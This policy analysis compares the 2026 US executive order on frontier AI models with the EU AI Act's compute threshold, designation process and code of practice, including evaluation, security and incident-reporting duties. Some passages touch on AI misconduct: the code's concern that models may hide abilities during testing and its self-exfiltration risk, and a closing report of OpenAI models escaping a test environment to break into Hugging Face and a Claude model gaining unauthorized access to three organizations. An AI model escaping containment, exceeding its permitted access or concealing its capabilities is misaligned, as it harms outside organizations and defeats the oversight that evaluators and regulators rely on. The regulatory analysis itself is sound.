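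In April 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that it was too dangerous to release publicly. The administration, which had preferred light regulation, began work on an order. On May 20, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft that asked companies to share models with the government at least 90 days before public release.

Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The draft set a minimum of 90 days, but the final order sets a maximum of 30, so a company that offered access for one day would still comply. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules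 for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits the shorter window to David Sacks, an influential adviser outside the White House, who also kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

The 2026 order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and setting a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates the models that qualify. The 2023 order used a compute threshold instead. The new process measures hacking ability directly, but it leaves out other risks that the 2023 order included, such as biological weapons and self-replication. A developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU's published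 criteria.

Everything the order asks of developers is voluntary. They can have a model assessed, share it and help choose the partners who get early access. The order bars using these provisions to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. Its firm deadlines apply to government agencies, which had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and 60 days to design the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service warns that important models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review period is too short.

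### A framework that companies could not copy

Officials presented the framework to selected companies on August 4, and the companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The government did not plan to publish it, and smaller labs were unhappy at being left out. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown.

Outsiders know about the framework mainly through unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework did not clearly define such abilities or risks. The closed-source requirement excludes open models, which anyone can download. The security provisions are more exact. During the 30-day review, companies would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which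 employees could use it and log who did.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, people at the meeting were not allowed to scan or photograph the document, so companies have had to rely partly on memory. One source summarized the definition of a covered model as "you know when you're making a new" frontier model. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, a gap that drew attention after an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Covering few companies did not guarantee detail, even on a duty as simple as reporting incidents.

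The NSA's secret benchmarks may be very precise, and there is a case for hiding them, since publishing the hacking tests could help attackers or let developers train for them. But the framework is not transparent in Diver's sense, because companies that aren't taking part cannot learn what it requires and the public cannot tell whether participants have complied.

### Voluntary in name

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable. KQ2, a local news outlet, reported that officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said the government had requested. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

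The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly called the arrangement a de facto preapproval regime in June. OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the government's concerns or wanted good relations, rather than out of fear, but a company that had just watched its rival lose a product would have found it hard to refuse. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mostly to the secrecy and the lack of any check by Congress or the courts.

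The export controls show both the strength and the weakness of executive action. They took effect within days and stopped a release, a power that neither executive order provided. But Congress wrote export-control law to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners, and the law has no procedure for deciding when a model is safe enough for Americans to use. Officials had great power over one company, but there was no published standard for it to meet.

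Informal instructions can change just as quickly. The administration asked developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but had dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Companies made more exact promises only through another voluntary deal. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House with four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, when the companies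 also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. Anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but the agreement sets no date for the auditor to finish.

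## The EU's computing threshold and its power to designate models

The US order of June 2026 leaves developers to ask the government whether a model counts as a frontier model, whereas the EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into a stricter tier, for models with systemic risk, unless its developer can show that it doesn't belong there. Providers, the Act's term for companies that put models on the EU market, must evaluate the models in this tier, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. A year later the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained the power to enforce them.

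Developers have kept using more compute, but the threshold has not changed. The Act therefore covers more models each year, although no one has voted to extend it, and its duties do not get any lighter.

### How a model enters the stricter tier

*Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places a model in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials can judge this with benchmarks and other technical tools, but only once there is a model to test. The Act therefore also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

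The definition gets harder to meet each year because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, but the compute threshold for the presumption has not changed. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 was close to the frontier. A new model trained with the same amount today might be well behind it, but it would still be presumed to meet the definition.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act expects providers to know in advance, because they must allocate computing resources before training on this scale. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate that developers can be fairly certain they will cross the threshold one to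 three weeks before the main training run begins. Providers may therefore notify the Commission before a model exists, when they can say little about its risks.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the tier if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

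The Commission can also designate models itself, including models below the computing threshold and models that a provider failed to report. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins the list with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output a model handles. The European Commission also mentions capability tests, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion is decisive. A provider must wait six months after designation to request a reassessment, and must give new reasons for the request.

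A panel of outside scientists can prompt a designation, but the Commission makes the decision. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, who can warn the AI Office about a model through a "qualified alert". At least a simple majority of the panel must vote for an alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began.

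Finally, the Commission can change the criteria or the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary.

In Diver's terms, the compute threshold is transparent but only roughly congruent with the law's purpose, since it can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Annex XIII follows that purpose more closely, but a provider could hardly use it to predict whether the Commission will designate a particular model. The AI Act applies an exact rule to most cases and a flexible standard to the exceptions.

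### Counting users as well as compute

The number of users differs most from compute as a criterion. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, examines how regulators could use it. In that study, "reach" means the number of people who interact directly with a model, not the number of developers a rule covers.

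CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarizes the researchers' argument that an unremarkable model can harm society if millions of people use it every day. A slight political bias, for example, might matter little in a research tool but a great deal in a popular chatbot. The researchers propose that providers report monthly user numbers, which most already track, and that the AI Office use them to decide when a model is popular enough for the stricter tier. Providers with only a few thousand users would not have to report.

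Reporting monthly user counts is a specific duty that costs little, so it could cover many providers. The duties that follow classification are more demanding. Röttger and colleagues accept that their approach could bring in more providers and would require regulators to develop expertise in bias and misinformation. A company with a popular but less capable model might then have to meet duties that legislators designed largely for the most capable models.

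### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of a model before training starts. It needs the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values that training sets, and the number of tokens, the small pieces of text from which the model learns. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. The total for a whole training run is therefore roughly:

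training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.6 times the EU's threshold. It would have crossed the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues checked the formula against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about this size. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

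The estimate includes only the parameters that are active for each token. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through a small part of the model. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion parameters per token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

The alternative is to estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieved. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of its peak speed, such a cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 18 days and 3.6 × 10^25 operations in about 64 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, like the one xAI completed in July 2024, would reach the threshold in about three days.

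The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. That difference doesn't matter for a model far above the threshold, but it could decide the status of a model near it. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design, but they suggest that providers report both figures so officials can compare them.

It is harder to say which computation counts. The Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and Recital 111 includes activities meant to improve a model before release. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters. They would exclude failed experiments and the compute used to generate reusable training data with another model, although they acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data among the activities that improve a model. If a developer combined ten models,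 each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, not the total of 10^26. They admit that developers could use this approach to hide compute.

The computing threshold is a precise number, but applying it can depend on an imprecise definition, and each clarification gives developers a new boundary to design around. The Commission also relies heavily on what providers tell it. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They find it unclear whether the Act lets officials demand records from cloud companies. Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, required companies to report large computing clusters.

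### Why compute is still the main test

Despite these problems, Erben and colleagues consider compute the best measure available before a model's release. They give the familiar arguments about capability, planning and cost, and add that outsiders may be able to verify compute without seeing trade secrets.

However, the link between training compute and capability has weakened. It was strongest when most improvements came from pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also improve models with smaller amounts of specialized training afterwards, with data produced by other models, and by letting a model reason for longer when it answers. This extra reasoning happens after training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold.

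Later training can take far less computation than pre-training. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the research institute AllenAI, a round of training on preferred and rejected answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, while the full model took about 4 × 10^25, nearly 100,000 times as much. The extra round raised the model's average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can greatly improve particular abilities, possibly including dangerous ones.

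More efficient training also lets developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. A regulator that wanted to cover every model above a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would soon have far more models to examine. Erben and colleagues instead recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They wrote as outside experts, and the Commission has not adopted their advice as its position.

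Their proposal makes sense if new dangers appear first in the most advanced models and society adapts before others catch up, but much less so for dangers that stay just as serious when cheaper models pose them. The Commission could fill that gap by designating such models, and Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they say that the threshold need not be perfect. Raising the threshold would therefore make the Commission's willingness to designate models much more important.

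### How a fixed line covers more and more models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross the EU's computing threshold by the end of 2028. They expected total AI compute to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of that year's training compute.

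| Models covered | April 2025 count | Forecast median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | – | 14–16 each year | 6–35 |

The April 2025 counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. They are now 20 months old, so the true number has almost certainly risen. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to project the number for dates from August 2025 to August 2026. Their results ranged from 25 models to about 2,000, which is too wide a range for a regulator to base its staffing on a single forecast.

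The forecast may be too high for the EU because it includes models that their developers never offer there, and perhaps image and video generators that the Act might not treat as general-purpose. It may be too low because its database lists only notable models. Kumar and Manning also leave out companies that modify someone else's model, although the Act could cover some of these companies. Either way, if the largest training runs grow fourfold to fivefold a year, they become ten times larger in about a year and a half, and a fixed threshold falls further behind them.

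Raising the line to 10^26 would therefore help only temporarily. The median forecast is that 81 models will have crossed that line by the end of 2028. That is well over twice as many as had crossed 10^25 in April 2025, and at least four times the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommend. A relative line, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, would keep the yearly number of models roughly stable. But a developer would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, which most keep secret. A rival training a bigger model could also move a model out of the tier without making it any safer.

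### More models or more companies

These forecasts count models, but the rule's reach also depends on the number of developers. If 15 companies produced the 165 models in the median forecast, each would be responsible for 11 on average. The rule would still cover few companies, and they could reuse much of their work, since a company doesn't need a new security team for every model. But they would have to evaluate each model, and the AI Office would have more results to read.

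If the models instead came from 80 companies, many of those companies would be smaller and less experienced, and an evaluation that is routine for Google might be a heavy burden for them. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train models at the largest scales, and cite xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers, but they do not forecast how many there will be.

A longer list of covered models does not necessarily mean that the Act covers more of the risk. If most of the risk comes from the leading companies' newest models, the Act would cover them with a threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26. Covering the additional models might add a lot of work and only a little protection, unless one of them has a dangerous ability that its developer has handled carelessly.

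### The dispute over raising the line

France and Germany pushed in 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to MLex, a news service on regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut the classification. Article 52 already contains a right of rebuttal, so these experts presumably wanted one easier to use. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules, and planned to tell member states about an update in September 2025.

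Governments worried about costs and at least one expert worried about safety supported a higher threshold. The two positions are compatible because a regulator with fewer models to cover could examine each one more closely. Companies with models just above 10^25 would benefit most, while developers of the largest models would keep all their obligations.

The update did not arrive on that schedule. An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the compute threshold among the year's priorities for review and ranked the systemic-risk criteria lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. Parliament and the member states amended the Act in May, mainly to address delays in technical standards and national governance, according to European Parliament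 Research's *AI Act* (2025). The copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^25 in September 2026, and by early December there was no public sign that the Commission had adopted a new figure.

There are reasonable arguments for waiting to raise the threshold. Companies plan training runs months ahead, and frequent changes would make planning harder. Raising the threshold now would also remove the duties attached to some models just as the AI Office begins to enforce them. But until it is raised, each new model above it creates duties for its provider and more work for the AI Office.

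### Designation below the line

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP by early December 2026. Article 52 requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection, but its official pages did not appear to include one. Some compliance websites describe designation decisions, in one case with an official-looking reference number, but no official source confirms them.

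The Commission has not designated any model below the compute threshold, though some may deserve it. The AI Office has had full enforcement powers only since August 2026, and a designation requires a reasoned case that a provider may contest. The scientific panel is also new, and first met in person on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Still, the power to designate was supposed to make up for the weaknesses of a compute threshold. Until the Commission uses it, the Act's reach in practice depends almost entirely on the 10^25 threshold, and capable models trained with less compute escape the stricter duties.

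### Duties for a few companies, applied to many

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a thorough evaluation took four people three months, a figure chosen only for illustration, the unit could evaluate 36 models a year. That would be enough for the roughly 30 models above the threshold in April 2025, but evaluating 165 models would take more than four and a half years.

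Paperwork is easier to extend to more companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Officials can send the same questions to 50 providers almost as easily as to five, though they still have to read the answers. Adding providers mostly strains the Office's capacity for expert judgments, such as whether a provider has tested a model well enough.

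So far, governments have responded to that pressure by trying to move the threshold rather than by making the duties vaguer for everyone above it. France and Germany wanted the full duties to apply to fewer companies, which fits the idea that detailed duties need narrow coverage. But the Commission has so far let coverage grow without loosening the duties. If it neither raises the threshold nor hires many more evaluators, the duties will legally apply equally to every provider above the threshold, but the AI Office will examine only a few of them closely.

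## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act imposes the duties in Article 53 on all providers of general-purpose models and adds those in Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The same legislators wrote both articles, the same office enforces them, and one code of practice explains how to comply with both. Comparing the two articles therefore shows how the detail changes when a rule covers fewer companies, without the political and legal differences that complicate comparisons between countries.

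### Short articles and a long code

Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, inform companies that build products on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. For systemic-risk models, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce risks, maintain cybersecurity, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

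Neither article is very specific. Article 55 covers fewer companies, but it doesn't name a particular test or set a number of days for reporting an incident. Almost all the detail is in the code, whose final version dates from July 10, 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text, which Zacherl helped to draft as a vice-chair. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers and have one commitment each, with eight measures in total. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and has ten commitments, 32 measures and four appendices.

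The smaller group of companies therefore has far more text to follow, but the text that applies to all providers is often just as exact. The transparency chapter includes a form that lists what a provider must document and who may request it. Providers must answer requests from companies that build on their models within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. The copyright chapter names the technical standard that web crawlers must follow when a website restricts their access. An engineer could check a crawler directly against that standard, but most of the safety chapter can't be checked this way.

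The chapters that apply to all providers become vague when the task is difficult. For example, companies must have "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards to keep their models from reproducing copyrighted work, but the code doesn't specify how effective those safeguards must be. The wording seems to depend at least as much on how well people understand a task as on how many companies have to do it.

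### Ten commitments on safety

Each of the ten safety commitments combines some exact requirements with some general ones.

| Commitment | Among its most exact requirements | What stays general |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and two weeks before release; review it at least every 12 months | It must be "state-of-the-art" |
| 2. Identify risks | Always consider four named risks | How many scenarios to develop |
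| 3. Analyze risks | Estimate both the probability and the severity of harm | The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" |
| 4. Decide whether risks are acceptable | Set measurable risk levels, at least one of them above the model's current level | What counts as "acceptable" |
| 5. Safety measures | None; the code gives examples | Measures must be "appropriate" |
| 6. Security | Encrypt stored weights to at least a 256-bit standard; check access rights every six months | How far to go beyond the basic security goal |
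| 7. Model report | Give it to the AI Office by release; update it every six months for the most capable models | How convincing the case for release must be |
| 8. Responsibility for risk | A model structure that separates risk managers from product managers | A "healthy risk culture" |
| 9. Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days | Which incidents are "serious" |
| 10. Records | Keep documentation for at least ten years | Publish summaries only as far as "necessary" |

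The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a company has to define levels of capability, explain how it uses them to judge the risk, and leave a safety margin. If the company judges a risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced that risk. This resembles the Seoul commitments but adds more steps, and the company still decides how much risk is too much.

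The code defines "state-of-the-art" loosely, as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond "best practice". Best practice, in turn, is whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as best. Because there are so few providers, a handful of companies largely set the baseline against which each is judged. An advantage of this wording is that the standard rises as methods improve, whereas a named test can go out of date, as Anthropic found in biology.

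The security commitment is much more concrete. Unlike the White House commitments, it describes the attackers: insiders, and outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An appendix pairs each security objective with a default way to meet it, such as background checks or an internal register of every device that stores model weights. A company may replace a default if its alternative meets the same objective. The default serves as a rule that is easy to follow, and the objective serves as a standard when the rule fits badly, so one text can more easily cover dissimilar firms.

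Similarly, under Commitment 8, a company that adopts the suggested division of responsibilities is presumed to comply. The text still left enough doubt to justify a separate guide. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on Measure 8.1, which sets out those responsibilities, because it needs the most clarification, and adds a detailed checklist. The detail is now spread across a short article, a commitment, its measures, and guidance on the measures.

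### Who tests a model, and how

The code requires both the company and independent outsiders to evaluate a model before its release. It specifies the conditions for testing fairly exactly but doesn't prescribe the tests.

Evaluators must try to draw out the model's full capabilities, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against the model hiding its abilities during testing. The team needs relevant expertise, and the code suggests a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' experience as evidence. The company should give the team adequate computing power, staff, engineering help and time, with at least 20 business days being appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, the team also gets access to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

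Outside evaluators should get the same kind of access. They count as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free to reach their own conclusions. This test could be hard to apply to a small firm that earns much of its income from one developer. The AI Office held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop report.

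A company can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found none who were qualified. The code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception makes sense while few people can do the work, but it means the duty's effect depends on how many companies have it. Most should find an evaluator if only five are competing for them, but with 80, many might truthfully report that they looked and failed, and they would go without outside evaluation even though the code's text hadn't changed.

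After releasing a model, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to one with minimal safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The drafters obtained a promise that was missing from all the company frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied.

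### The report due by release

Before it releases a systemic-risk model, a company must write a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report describes how the company built the model, how it wants the model to behave, and its safeguards and their limits. It also includes every evaluation result relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only flattering samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

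The AI Office must receive the report by the day of release, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The code doesn't require the company to wait for a response, so the office may receive hundreds of pages on the same day the public gets the model. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later and supply a shorter one in the meantime. Because the report can arrive this late, its detail helps officials investigate a release but does little to help them prevent it.

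The company has to update the report when something seriously undermines its case for release, such as an incident or a marked change in what the model can do. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the company must finish the update before releasing that change. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

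The code replaces "without undue delay" with a deadline for each type of harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

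The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report a reasonable suspicion without waiting for proof. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response, but the analysis of causes can come later. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

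These are about the most exact duties in the chapter, but they apply only to incidents that count as "serious". The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, which the code adds. There is no separate deadline for near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

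### Lighter duties for small firms and weaker models

Under the code, small and medium-sized companies can put less detail in their model reports, have one board member oversee risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations. The code doesn't give them more time to report an incident. The apparent reasoning is that small firms need relief from elaborate work but can meet a simple deadline.

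The code also lets a company skip the external evaluation and some of the updates for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. A model qualifies if it does no better than the reference model on suitable tests, presents no materially different scenarios for harm, and has no known difference that would make it riskier. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full process.

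This arrangement reduces the work created by a low compute threshold, since a provider with many ordinary models doesn't have to examine each one as if it were new. It will mainly help companies that already have a suitable model for comparison. A company may assume that it knows enough about its own older models, but to use another developer's model it needs that model's weights and all the information required for a full assessment. A small newcomer may therefore have to do a full assessment of its first model.

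### How the drafters reached this much detail

The Act left the details to codes of practice, due by May 2025. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took about nine months and finished ten weeks late. Hundreds of companies, researchers and civil-society groups commented on successive drafts. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs of the safety chapter, and one vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had co-written *From Principles to Rules*. The final text looks much like what that paper recommended, with exact rules for reporting and more general standards for judging risk.

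In a statement that Zacherl reprints with the final text, the chairs say they drafted the chapter on the assumption that "only about 5-15 providers" would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They had repeatedly told the AI Office this. The first draft, from November 2024, had warned that the text might need major changes, such as more tiers, if the number of providers or models turned out to be much larger.

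This is strong evidence for a tradeoff between specificity and reach, because the people who wrote the detailed duties say they wrote them for a small group. In the same statement, they urge the Commission to update the threshold, let providers contest their classification quickly, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier of capability. Each remedy would narrow the rule's coverage without changing its duties.

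However, they give a legal reason for the small number, which is that the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. They don't claim that a detailed code for 50 companies would be impossible. The incident deadlines would probably work for 50 companies without change, but the external evaluations probably wouldn't.

The code's voluntary status also made the detail easier to accept. A provider can show compliance with the Act by signing the code or by another means. A company that objects to a particular measure can decline to sign, so the drafters didn't need every company to agree, whereas the White House did in 2023. But the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a company that refuses to sign still has every duty in Articles 53 and 55.

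### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. It also included smaller firms, many of which had no systemic-risk model and so were not immediately affected by the safety chapter. OpenAI remained a full signatory in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

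xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter's aims but complained that the copyright rules went too far and that other parts of the code would hold back innovation. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the text created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

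xAI's choice counts against the idea that companies mostly resist detail, because it accepted the longest and most detailed chapter and rejected two short ones. Meta's objection fits that idea better. When the law says only that a company must evaluate its model, each additional measure gives the company something to call an overreach.

Critics argued that companies had too much influence on the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the large developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs while civil-society groups had far less access. Other critics objected when the drafters took discrimination and several other risks off the list of risks that companies must always assess. The final list has only the four named risks. Companies must still consider wider risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom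 to conclude that their models don't pose any.

The chairs reply that they took comments from civil society and independent experts as well as providers, and had to make difficult tradeoffs within legal limits. The code's text partly supports them. It provides for evaluators to publish without interference, which companies had not volunteered to allow, and Meta would probably not have refused a code that only described its existing practices. But the critics' account fits the parts that let each company decide what risk is acceptable. The drafters may have left that open because nobody knew how to set a common limit, because companies would have fought one, or both.

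### Enforcement since August 2026

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a provider just for ignoring a request for information. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a further regulation, in force since August 10, on how officials get access to a model and how a company can defend itself.

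According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first formal requests, sent on August 24, included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that officials wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor use after release. The code has detailed measures on all three subjects, so officials could compare the answers with those measures.

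Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It picked those that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Officials can easily see when a summary is missing, so they could pursue this duty across dozens of companies. They sent the security questions only to some providers, partly because they were already in close contact with others. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The code's chairs had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone.

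### The Hugging Face intrusion

The incident rules faced a serious test before the Commission could issue fines. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three organizations.

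Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. According to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint may be unfair to the companies. The unsigned *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, although this is weak evidence. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported the intrusion to the AI Office.

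It is harder to establish whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline. The five days began when the company realized its models were involved, and only the company knows exactly when that was. Outsiders can't easily check a deadline unless they can see when the period began.

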